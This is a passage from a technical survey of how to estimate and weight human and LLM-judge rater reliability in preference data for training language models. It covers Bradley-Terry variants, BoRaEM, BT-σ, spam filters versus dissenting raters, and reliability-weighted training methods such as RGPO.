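The two forms make the same predictions for perfect, random and reversed raters, but different predictions for mediocre ones. In Crowd-BT, a rater with η = 0.66 also chooses the better output 62% of the time when the gap is 2. The next table compares the two mediocre raters on harder and easier pairs.

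| Gap | β = 1 or η = 1 | β = 0.25 | η = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 56% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 65% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 88% | 66% |

On easy pairs, the rater with β = 0.25 improves towards 100%, while the one with η = 0.66 stays at 66%. The Boltzmann-rational form therefore suits raters who miss small differences but notice large ones, and Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes click without looking. The choice of form also affects how much a single misclick lowers a rater's estimated reliability. If a careful rater misclicks on a pair with a gap of 8, the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 assigns the misclick a probability of 1 in 3,000, so the estimate of β drops sharply. Crowd-BT with η = 0.95 assigns it a probability of 5%.

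Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prefer the multiplier β for judge models, which they say rarely behave like adversaries but vary in how well they detect small differences. The multiplier also determines each rater's weight. When two outputs are close in quality, the information in one choice is proportional to β², so a developer learns as much about the gap from sixteen choices by a rater with β = 0.25 as from one choice by a rater with β = 1.

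### Fixing the scale and the direction

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap between the two outputs' scores. Doubling every score and halving every β leaves the predictions unchanged, so a β of 0.5 can't be interpreted until the developer fixes a scale.

Suppose two raters have β = 1 and β = 0.25, and the gap between two outputs is 2. Xu and colleagues require the β values to multiply to 1, which gives 2 and 0.5, with a gap of 1. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, require them to average 1, which gives 1.6 and 0.4, with a gap of 1.25. The first rater's β is four times the second's under either rule, but a cut-off such as "drop everyone below 0.5" would remove the second rater only under Yu, Wang and colleagues' rule.

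The direction of the scores is also ambiguous, as with label switching in Dawid-Skene. Reversing every score leaves the predictions unchanged if every β also changes sign or, in Crowd-BT, if every η becomes 1 − η. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters comparing 400 pairs of items, with ten raters per pair, and measured the share of item pairs each method ordered correctly.

| Average η | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from η = 1 for everyone | Crowd-BT, starting from each rater's accuracy on five known pairs |
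|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 0.17 | 14% | 12% | 88% |

When most raters were worse than random, Crowd-BT produced a good ranking in reverse order, and five pairs with known answers per rater were enough to correct it. The 85% in the middle row may be partly due to luck, because the ordinary model started at 54%, and another sample of the same kind of raters could have put it below 50%.

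Known pairs also help with a bias that the raters share. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that if a judge adds points for some feature of an output, such as its length, an ordinary pairwise model estimates the sum of quality and those points. More comparisons make that estimate more precise but don't separate the two.

### Raters who see only close pairs

A rater with β = 1 who compares outputs 0.5 points apart picks the better one 62% of the time, and so does a rater with β = 0.25 who compares outputs 2 points apart. A developer who scores raters by how often they agree with the final ranking would call them equally reliable, although the first is four times as sensitive to quality. This mistake could easily happen in a pipeline that sends its hardest pairs to its best raters.

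The Boltzmann-rational model can distinguish the two if other raters' comparisons show how large the gaps are, but it needs more data for the rater with the close pairs. If the gaps are known, the standard error of the careful rater's β is 0.22 after 50 comparisons with a gap of 2, and 0.58 after 50 with a gap of 0.5. Reducing the second error to 0.22 would take about seven times as many comparisons. If all the outputs are equally good, no amount of data will help, because every rater chooses at random. Xu and colleagues exclude this case from their proof that the parameters have a unique solution.

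### BoRaEM

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the Boltzmann-rational model with an expectation-maximization algorithm called BoRaEM. The expectation step gives each comparison a weight

w = tanh(x/2) / (2x)

where x is the rater's current β times the winner's score minus the loser's. The weight is 1/4 when the model considers the pair a toss-up, and it falls as the model becomes more certain of either result. With these weights fixed, the problem becomes a quadratic one that the algorithm can solve exactly for the raters or for the scores. For each rater,

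β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of w × d²)

where d is the score of the output the rater chose minus the score of the other one. Choosing the higher-scored output adds to the numerator and choosing the lower-scored one subtracts from it, so a random rater ends up near 0 and a reversed one below 0. The algorithm then holds the raters fixed and solves a set of linear equations for the scores. It alternates between the two until they settle, recalculates the weights, and rescales the scores to have mean 0 and a root-mean-square of 1. Every rater starts at β = 0.8, which sets the direction by assuming that raters are mostly better than random.

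BoRaEM also adds a constant to the denominator, which pulls uncertain estimates towards 0, the value for a random rater. Suppose a rater with β = 1 makes ten comparisons and picks the higher-scored output exactly as often as the model predicts. With the default settings and known scores, the estimate is 0.83 if the scores in every pair differ by 2, but only 0.38 if they differ by 0.5. With the closer pairs, the rater needs about a hundred comparisons for the estimate to reach 0.86. Before treating a low β as a sign of a bad rater, a developer should check how many comparisons the rater made and how close the scores were.

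The convergence result has two parts. First, as is usual for expectation-maximization, no round lowers the likelihood. Second, any solution that the alternating steps settle on within a round is close to the best one for that round, with an error bound that depends on how well one set of scores and one β per rater can fit that round's targets. Neither part guarantees that the final answer is the best overall or that it matches the true scores and reliabilities.

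The conditions for the second part are also narrow. All scores must lie within 0.1 of zero, so even the best rater would choose the better output at most 55% of the time. The proof requires many more comparisons than the number of raters times the number of outputs, but also assumes that no rater's comparisons form a loop. A rater who compares K outputs without forming a loop can cover at most K − 1 different pairs, so the two requirements can hardly both hold. The larger of the study's two real datasets has 250,249 comparisons, far fewer than the number of raters times the number of items, which is 37 million. The support for BoRaEM therefore comes from its test results.

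In that dataset, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, and the true ages were known. In the other, 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read. HBTL is an earlier method that fits the same model by gradient descent.

| Method | Face ages, accuracy | Time | Reading difficulty, accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 0.9 s | 68.04% | 1.4 s |
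| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 138 s | 70.02% | 84 s |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 83 s | 69.53% | 78 s |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 6.6 s | 69.59% | 8.3 s |

Modelling rater reliability adds 0.2 points on the first dataset and up to 2 on the second. Neither form of the model clearly beats the other. BoRaEM's main advantage over the other reliability models is speed. The gain on face ages may be small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed easy test questions.

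Shejole and colleagues then reintroduced bad raters, adding between 0.1 and 0.8 artificial raters for each real one. At the highest level, artificial raters made up 44.4% of the pool. In three tests, they chose at random, favoured one side of the screen, or reversed the right answer, and a fourth test mixed all three kinds. BoRaEM, HBTL and a model closely related to HBTL did best in every test, followed by Crowd-BT, while the ordinary model's results dropped substantially.

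Reversed answers harm the ordinary model more than random answers do. If real raters choose the better output 88% of the time, that output wins 71% of its comparisons when 44.4% of the pool chooses at random, but only 54% when the same share reverses its answers. A model with a β for each rater can discount the random raters and use the reversed answers as evidence. The tests did not include a pool where most raters reversed their answers, the condition under which Crowd-BT's ranking came out reversed in the 2013 simulation.

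### BT-σ for panels of judge models

Judge models can give a probability that A is better instead of a bare choice. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to the probabilities from a whole panel gives the same result as averaging the judges first. This is because the best fit depends on the sum of the judges' probabilities, and every judge has the same weight in that sum. If one judge gives A a 90% chance and another gives it 30%, the model is fitted to 60%, whichever judge is better.

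Their method, BT-σ, divides the gap by a parameter for each judge:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / σ))

This σ is 1/β in the Boltzmann-rational model, so a large value means an unreliable judge. BT-σ estimates σ together with the scores, without human labels. Before fitting, Qian and colleagues average each pair's probabilities over both presentation orders to reduce position bias.

The parameter 1/σ depends on both how confident a judge's probabilities are and whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose the panel's scores put summary A one point above B, and B one point above C. A hesitant judge prefers A to B with probability 60%, B to C with 60%, and A to C with 69%. The best-fitting value of 1/σ for this judge is 0.41. A confident judge prefers A to B with probability 90%, B to C with 90%, and C to A with 90%. These preferences are circular, so no ranking can fit all three,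 and the best-fitting value of 1/σ is 0.

Qian and colleagues call the share of triples that form such a loop the cycle rate. Someone who picks at random produces a loop in a quarter of triples. So would a careful rater making separate choices among three equally good outputs, so cycle rates are comparable only between judges who saw the same outputs. Across eight small open-weight judges, 1/σ correlated at 0.90 with the absence of cycles on SummEval's news summaries and at 0.93 on Topical-Chat's chat responses. It correlated less strongly with the judges' agreement with human ratings, at 0.72 and 0.67.

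The gap between those correlations makes sense, because cycles are a sign of inconsistency rather than error. A judge that always prefers the longer summary never produces a cycle. Like AGORA, BT-σ can carry over a bias that most of its judges share, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. They also report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for judgments of how engaging the Topical-Chat responses were, which looks too high. With six responses and one consistent verdict per pair, at most 8 of the 20 triples can be cycles, a rate of 0.40. They may have counted cycles before correcting for the order in which responses were shown, in which case the rate includes the effect of position bias.

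The table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings. The third benchmark, NovelEval, asks judges how relevant passages are to a question.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability, eight judges | 0.452 | 0.546 | 0.436 |
| One Bradley-Terry model for all eight | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| BT-σ, eight judges | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| Bradley-Terry with Gemma 2 9B alone | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.453 |

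Fitting a single ranking accounts for most of the improvement on the first two benchmarks, and the judge parameter adds between 0.01 and 0.02 on all three. The significance tests compare the new methods with the average win probability, so they don't establish that the gain from the judge parameter is more than chance. NovelEval is weak evidence because the researchers kept only 7 of its 21 questions and dropped those where the judges' rankings had almost no correlation with the human ones.

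The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, as in Ahn's tests of AGORA. On Topical-Chat, when the researchers reduced Gemma 2 9B's probabilities to plain choices, it scored 0.637, higher than any method using all eight judges.

Crowd-BT scored 0.484 on SummEval, below BT-σ, but it uses only plain choices, while BT-σ uses probabilities. When BT-σ also used only plain choices, it scored 0.483. The difference therefore seems to come from the extra information in the probabilities, not from how each method represents reliability. BT-σ gets those probabilities from the model's internal output values, which many closed models don't expose.

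Xu and colleagues found larger gains with a more uneven panel of six weak judges and two strong ones. Modelling reliability raised the rank correlation with their reference ranking of language models from 0.83 to 0.92. However, they produced that reference by fitting the same reliability model to more data, which favours that model. On Chatbot Arena, where human votes provided an independent ranking, the correlation rose from 0.970 to 0.996. In their simulations, the ordinary model's confidence intervals shrank around slightly wrong scores as data accumulated, so they contained the true values less and less often.

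### What the comparisons must contain

Any model of this kind needs a chain of comparisons linking all the outputs. If two groups of outputs have no comparisons between them, the data can't show which group is better. If one group wins every comparison with the other, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. Chen and colleagues keep the scores finite by adding an imaginary item that every output beats once and loses to once.

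Comparing only the minimum number of pairs needed to connect every item gives a poor ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked 45 language models, keeping the total number of comparisons fixed while varying how many of the 990 possible pairs they covered. The ranking from 44 pairs, the minimum, had a correlation of 0.61 with the ranking from the full design, and doubling the number of pairs to 88 raised the correlation to 0.82.

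Raters also need to have at least two outputs of different quality in common, so that both respond to the same gap in quality. Suppose rater 1 compares outputs A, B and C, and rater 2 compares C, D and E. They share only C, so a developer could double rater 2's β and halve the distances from C to D and E without changing any prediction.

Estimating reliability also requires enough comparisons from each rater. When Xu and colleagues had few comparisons in total, spreading them over more judges made the rankings worse, because the estimate of each judge's parameter became noisier. Adding judges helped when there were many comparisons. Shejole and colleagues found that the ordinary model beat BoRaEM and Crowd-BT on sparse simulated data without adversaries, in tests with as few as four comparisons per rater.

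Many preference datasets fail these requirements because each prompt has a single pair of outputs, judged by a single rater. An unexpected choice could then mean that the rater is unreliable or that the two outputs are of similar quality, and the choices alone can't show which. Having all raters judge a shared set of pairs would solve this for outputs in that set. A reward model can link the remaining prompts because it predicts scores from the text, but its errors will also affect the reliability estimates.

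## Telling a bad rater from one who disagrees

The reliability models in the last two sections assume one true label for each output, or one true ranking, and treat departures from it as error. This can badly misrepresent a minority. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in length. Eight in ten raters prefer the short answer, two in ten prefer the detailed one, and everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time. Short answers win 74% of the comparisons, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model puts them about 1 point ahead. Crowd-BT can fit the choices exactly by treating the minority as people who reverse every preference. It then counts their votes for detailed answers as evidence that short ones are better, and puts short answers at least 2.2 points ahead.

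### The case for removing bad raters

Many bad ratings have nothing to do with values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and interface problems among the invalid reasons for a label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing such mistakes and clarifying the task, while keeping disagreements that come from personal beliefs. Raters can also lack the knowledge to judge an answer, and so approve a dangerous dose of a drug.

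Keeping bad raters doesn't protect dissenters either. If 55% of genuine raters call a conversation unsafe, but 15% of the whole pool answers "safe" to everything, the share of "unsafe" labels falls to 47% and the majority verdict becomes "safe".

### The case for keeping dissenters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied pairs of answers that several people had compared. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In the samples the researchers read, factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt contributed to more than 75% of the disagreements. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53.

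If such disagreements reflect taste, down-weighting dissenters makes the reward favour the majority's taste. The reward models in the study already favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every rater's label. The public release of HelpSteer2 also left out the samples with high disagreement, so some dissent was missing from the data before any training.

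Ratings can also differ by demographic group. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images. Black raters tended to give higher harm scores than white raters, and women higher scores than men. A filter that removes raters whose scores are far from the average could therefore remove more people from some groups than from others.

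The group differences were modest. A Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score than a white rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Zhang and colleagues' categories describe how the answers differ, but not always why a rater chose one. A short answer may be chosen by a thoughtful rater who prefers it or by a hurried rater who wants to avoid reading the other.

### Answers with no preference behind them

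Both cases assume that an attentive rater has an opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that such a rater often has none. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times.

Besides genuine preferences, raters give three other kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to click something. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot, from whatever seems important at that moment. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for example when a rater misreads it.

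In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases where one person gave an identical exchange two scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

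The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and classified them by judgment. But they do suggest that if a person has no view about a greeting, the developer should drop that item or allow "no preference", and can keep the person's other ratings. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency in the harm ratings the researchers studied, so screening people in advance probably wouldn't remove it.

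### What spam filters remove

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested whether common filters can remove bad raters without removing dissenters. The test needed datasets that still included the ratings of known spammers, and only 2 of the 22 considered were usable.

One was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The dataset's creators marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, 40 of whom counted as spammers. The workers answered 16 questions about their own experiences on a seven-point scale, so differences of opinion were expected.

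The researchers ranked the raters by three scores and removed the lowest-ranked first. The scores were MACE's estimate of competence, average Cohen's kappa with the other raters, and CrowdTruth's worker quality score. The CrowdTruth score also measures agreement, but it penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items.

Treating every rater as genuine is correct for 85% of raters in DICES-350 and 81% in the survey. A filter beats this baseline only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers. No filter beat it in the survey, so at least half of the raters removed at every cut-off were genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat the baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best at 2 to 4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline.

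Fleisig and colleagues also compared each item's average label after filtering with its average among genuine raters. In the survey, this error changed little until the filters had removed about 5% of raters, then grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other two filters. The filters also tended to make the remaining labels less varied, CrowdTruth most of all.

They therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters this way. That is about 6 people in DICES-350 and 10 in the survey, so even a filter that made no mistakes would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES-350 and 30 of the 40 in the survey. Agreement-based filtering can catch a few extreme cases, but it can't remove most of the spammers when they make up 15 to 19% of the raters.

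Neither their scores nor the variety of their answers distinguished most spammers from genuine raters. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer every time. To see why the filters missed so many, the researchers replaced the real spammers with artificial ones. All three filters found spammers who answered at random. When the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, all three filters failed on the survey. In DICES-350, MACE found every one of these spammers, but kappa and CrowdTruth did worse than removing nobody. Someone who always gives the most common answer often agrees with other people, and on a divisive topic can agree with them more than a sincere dissenter does.

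The finding about fixed answers partly reflects how bad raters were identified. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) excluded raters for reasons that included giving every conversation the same label and working suspiciously fast. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) identified spam in its survey by reading the free-text answers, and there the spammers' ratings stood out less. The better-supported finding is that ratings alone often fail to identify spammers.

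### Is the erratic rater the bad one?

A consistent rater is not necessarily a reliable one. In the simple rater model, a person who always gives the same score has no noise (σ = 0) but also no discrimination (a = 0), so their reliability is zero. The effect on selection depends on which score they give. If it is low or average, the outputs they rate rarely reach the top. But if one of two raters gives every output a high score of 3 and the other is careful, about 96% of the top 5% comes from the first rater. Those outputs have an average quality of 0, compared with 0.79 for the erratic rater's outputs in the earlier example.

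A careful rater who disagrees with the others can look erratic. Suppose a rater's scores scatter around the agreed scores with a standard deviation of 2, but the noise measured from hidden repeats is only 0.5. The stable part of the scatter then has a standard deviation of √(2² − 0.5²) = 1.94. Nearly all of this rater's apparent noise is therefore consistent disagreement, which could come from different values, a fixed bias or a gap in knowledge.

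Raters with strong, unusual views also give widely spread scores, so selection can favour their tastes as well as the mistakes of careless raters.

### Tests that separate the cases

No single test distinguishes all the kinds of rater, but they leave different patterns across several tests.

| Rater | Hidden repeats | Factual anchors | Time and attention checks | Stated reasons | Pattern in disagreements |
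|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Differ | Near chance | Often fails | Empty or generic | None |
| Always gives one answer | Match | Right only when that answer is right | Can pass if that answer is right | Empty or generic | Same answer whatever the item |
| Lacks knowledge | Often match | Wrong on some topics | Passes | Specific but mistaken | Follows the topic |
| Has different values | Match | Right | Passes | Specific and relevant | Follows features of the output |
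| Has no settled view | Differ on some items | Right | Passes | Change between occasions | Little on those items |

Attention checks need different right answers, or a rater who always gives the same answer can pass them all. Rastogi and colleagues used five harmless images, such as a photo of an Irish dog, so anyone who always clicked "not at all harmful" would pass. They therefore flagged raters who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in about 55 images. They also flagged raters who failed attention checks, spent under 20 minutes in total, left fewer than two comments, or answered inconsistently.

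None of these flags depended on agreement with other raters. A flag only triggered a manual review, in which substantive comments could keep a rater from being excluded. The review matters because a sincere person with a high tolerance for offensive images could easily choose "not harmful" 35 times.

The time a rater spends on a task is weak evidence of care by itself. Workers told Huang and colleagues that when a task has a minimum response time, they often do something else until it has passed. Written reasons gave the researchers more evidence in 2023, but a careless rater can now have a language model write them. This is harder to do when raters are asked about a detail of the output, or are asked for their reason again on an item they haven't been told is a repeat.

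Repeated items also can't show whether two raters understand a criterion the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another consistently takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Their disagreement may disappear once the instructions say which is meant, so a developer should ask raters how they understood the criterion before concluding that they hold different values.

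The remaining test is whether a rater's disagreements are predictable. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) likewise distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Suppose a rater departs from the majority on 60 pairs and chooses the shorter answer in 55 of them. If length played no part, the rater would be expected to choose the shorter answer in 30, give or take about 4. The developer should check the pattern on new pairs, since a search through many features will find some patterns by chance.

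A rater who never reads the longer answer would produce the same pattern as one who values brevity. Anchors can separate the two if the shorter answer is sometimes plainly wrong, because the rater who values brevity should reject it, while the one taking a shortcut will still choose it.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical version of this test. They used a dataset in which four people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. The model splits the variation in those judgments into four parts:

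| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 |
| How hard the item was to judge | 0.94 |
| Which judge was assessing which labeller | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people. But the largest part is how strict each person is, which can vary without any difference in values. The part specific to particular pairs of people is better evidence of shared interpretations, but it is only a tenth of the total. Some of it could arise because, in four of the sixteen pairs, a person is judging their own labels. The researchers also warn that people may agree consistently because they share expertise or a mental shortcut. The design is still useful because it tests whether people stand by their own reasoning as well as whether they agree with others.

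Linking disagreements to demographic groups requires honest answers about demographics. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 52% of workers said that questions about age would lead them to answer untruthfully, and 42% said the same about gender.

### Decisions that remain choices of value

Even with perfect tests, the developer would still have to decide what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters: extending the developer's own judgment to more cases, providing evidence about a fact or about a community's views, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. The role determines whether disagreement is a reason to remove a rater.

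| Question for raters | Role that Coyne recommends | Is disagreement a reason for removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes, if the rater is often wrong on known answers |
| Is it offensive to repeat the offensive words in popular songs? | Evidence about a community's views | No |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extending the developer's judgment | Yes, if the rater can't apply the developer's standard |
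| Should the model say who won a disputed election, or decline to answer? | Authority | No |

Developers have handled disagreement among raters differently. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened candidate raters partly by agreement with their own labels, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Anthropic's researchers, in work also published in 2022, let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few who produced very poor data. Coyne argues that problems arise when a developer mixes the roles, for example by recruiting a representative group and then removing the people who disagree with the developer.

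Vague instructions can cause the same problem. OpenAI asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Some apparent disagreement may come from raters interpreting the instructions differently.

Sorting questions into these roles is itself a value judgment, since calling a contested question factual gives the developer grounds to remove dissenters. Choosing how to combine sincere ratings is also a value judgment. Suppose every rater has passed every test, and 80% find a joke harmless while 20% find it demeaning. Majority rule treats the joke as harmless, averaging lowers its reward a little, and a rule that prioritises the people most affected might penalise it heavily. Collecting more ratings would make these percentages more precise, but it wouldn't determine which rule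 to use.

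## Weighting and recalibrating raters in training

After estimating how reliable the raters are and deciding which disagreements to treat as errors, a developer can use the estimates in training to give more weight to reliable raters or to training pairs whose labels seem trustworthy, or to recalibrate every rater's scores to a common scale. Weighting reduces the effect of rater noise, while recalibration leaves the noise in place but corrects for differences in how leniently raters score and how sharply they distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

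### Inverse-variance weights

Suppose two judges score the same output, with a = 1, no leniency and independent errors. If the first judge's score has weight w and the second's has weight 1 − w, the error in the weighted average has the variance

w² × σ₁² + (1 − w)² × σ₂²

This is smallest when w × σ₁² = (1 − w) × σ₂², so each judge's weight should be proportional to 1/σ². The variance is then

1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

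For the earlier pair of judges with σ = 0.3 and σ = 2, the values of 1/σ² are 11.1 and 0.25, so the precise judge gets 97.8% of the weight. The error variance is 1/11.36 = 0.088, which gives a reliability of 1/1.088 = 0.919, barely above the 0.917 that the precise judge has alone. A second precise judge would raise reliability to 0.957.

If the judges differ in discrimination, a, the developer should first divide each judge's scores by a, which changes the noise from σ to σ/a. The barely discriminating judge (a = 0.2, σ = 0.5) then has a noise of 2.5 and should get even less weight than the noisy judge.

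These weights can go wrong in two ways. If the developer estimates σ from repeated calls instead of anchors, a judge that gives the same wrong score every time will seem to have σ = 0 and get all the weight. Judges may also share errors. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weighted average has a reliability of 0.908, which is lower than the precise judge's alone. Including the noisy judge starts to reduce reliability at a correlation of only about 0.08.

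### Dividing a budget among judges

Judges also differ in price. If a developer spends an amount m on scoring one output and a judge costs c per call, the developer gets m/c scores, and their average has an error variance of c × σ² / m. The judge with the lowest c × σ² is therefore the best value. Of the two judges above, this is the more precise one unless it costs more than 44 times as much per call as the other.

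*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer who knows the variance of each judge's scores on each output never needs more than one judge per output, though the best judge can differ from one output to the next. Outputs that are hard to score should get more of the budget. An output with four times the variance should get twice the money if the goal is to minimise the total squared error, and four times the money if the goal is to minimise the largest error.

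In practice the variances are unknown, so their algorithm works in two phases. Every judge first scores every output several times, and the algorithm estimates each variance from the spread of those scores. It adds a safety margin to each estimate so that a judge doesn't look perfect just because a few scores happen to agree. It then uses the rest of the budget as if the estimates were correct and weights the new scores by inverse variance. With a large enough budget, the error is nearly as small as if the developer had known the variances.

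Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on HelpSteer2 outputs that Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 and a Qwen model had each scored many times. It beat dividing the budget equally, but its error levelled off above zero, possibly because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus scores treated as the truth. The theory assumes that every judge is right on average, which the researchers describe as an approximation that may hold after calibration. The first phase also takes up a large share of the scores in a pipeline that can collect only a few per output. Such a pipeline could instead estimate one variance per judge for each type of prompt.

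### Weighting raters in a reward model

Preference data usually has too few labels per pair to average, but a developer can still weight the raters when fitting the reward model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes multiplying each rater's contribution to the training loss by that rater's reliability:

loss = sum over raters of (reliability × loss on that rater's labels)

In the earlier example with a careful and a random rater, weighting both raters equally shrank a true gap of 2 points to 0.8. If the random rater's labels count for a quarter as much as the careful rater's, the better output's weighted win rate is (0.88 + 0.25 × 0.5) / 1.25 = 80%, and the fitted gap rises to 1.4.

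Weighting raters can also correct the order of the outputs. In the earlier example, where half of the raters couldn't check facts, giving those raters a weight below about 0.65 on factual comparisons makes accuracy count for more than formatting again. They can still judge formatting well, so a separate weight for each criterion would preserve the value of their formatting labels.

The proposed reliability score combines several measures of consistency, such as whether a rater gives the same answer at different times or when the wording changes. The developer can average these measures or use only the lowest. Either way, a rater who always picks the longer output would score very well. When the question has a right answer, accuracy on anchors is therefore a safer basis for the weights.

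### RGPO: estimated labels and weighted pairs

When several people have compared the same two outputs, a developer can weight the pair instead of the rater. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026) does this with reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO). RGPO builds on DPO, which makes the chosen output in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model.

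RGPO first runs the Dawid-Skene model on three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It uses the estimated label instead of the majority vote and leaves pairs labeled as ties out of training. A rater's reliability is the average of the diagonal of their confusion matrix, which is their chance of giving the right label, averaged over the three true labels.

The second step measures how far the raters agree. Ignoring tie votes, let P be the share of votes for A, with each vote weighted by the rater's reliability. Then

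consistency = 1 + P × log₂P + (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

pair weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(consistency / λ))

The consistency is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the weighted vote is evenly split. The pair's DPO loss is multiplied by the pair weight, with λ = 1 by default.

The resulting weights differ only moderately. With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets 0.88, a three-to-one split gets 0.59 and an even split gets 0.50. Reliability has little influence at this step. If two raters with a reliability of 0.8 choose A and two with 0.5 choose B, the weight is 0.52, compared with 0.50 when all four are equally reliable. If one rater chooses A and the other three call a tie, the single vote counts as full agreement, however unreliable that rater is, although the first step may already have discarded the pair.

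The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 raters, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to DPO and to two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, against an older version of GPT-4. Before this training, Llama-3-8B won 36.9% and Qwen2.5-7B won 74.4%.

| Training data and method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B with RGPO |
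|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0% | 36.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1% | 26.1% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0% | 41.8% | 76.4% | 78.5% |

RGPO raised the win rate in ten of the twelve comparisons, and four of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gains were with SimPO on HelpSteer2. Ordinary training had badly damaged both models there, and even with RGPO they ended up worse than before training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose in all twelve comparisons.

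Most of the benefit seems to come from the estimated labels. When Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO on MultiPref, those labels alone raised the Arena-Hard result from 43.7% to 45.4%, while the pair weights alone lowered it to 42.5%. Using the consistency itself as the weight, which gives evenly split pairs no weight, removed the gain on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. The researchers attribute this to weaker and less stable updates, but contested pairs may also contain information that this weighting discards.

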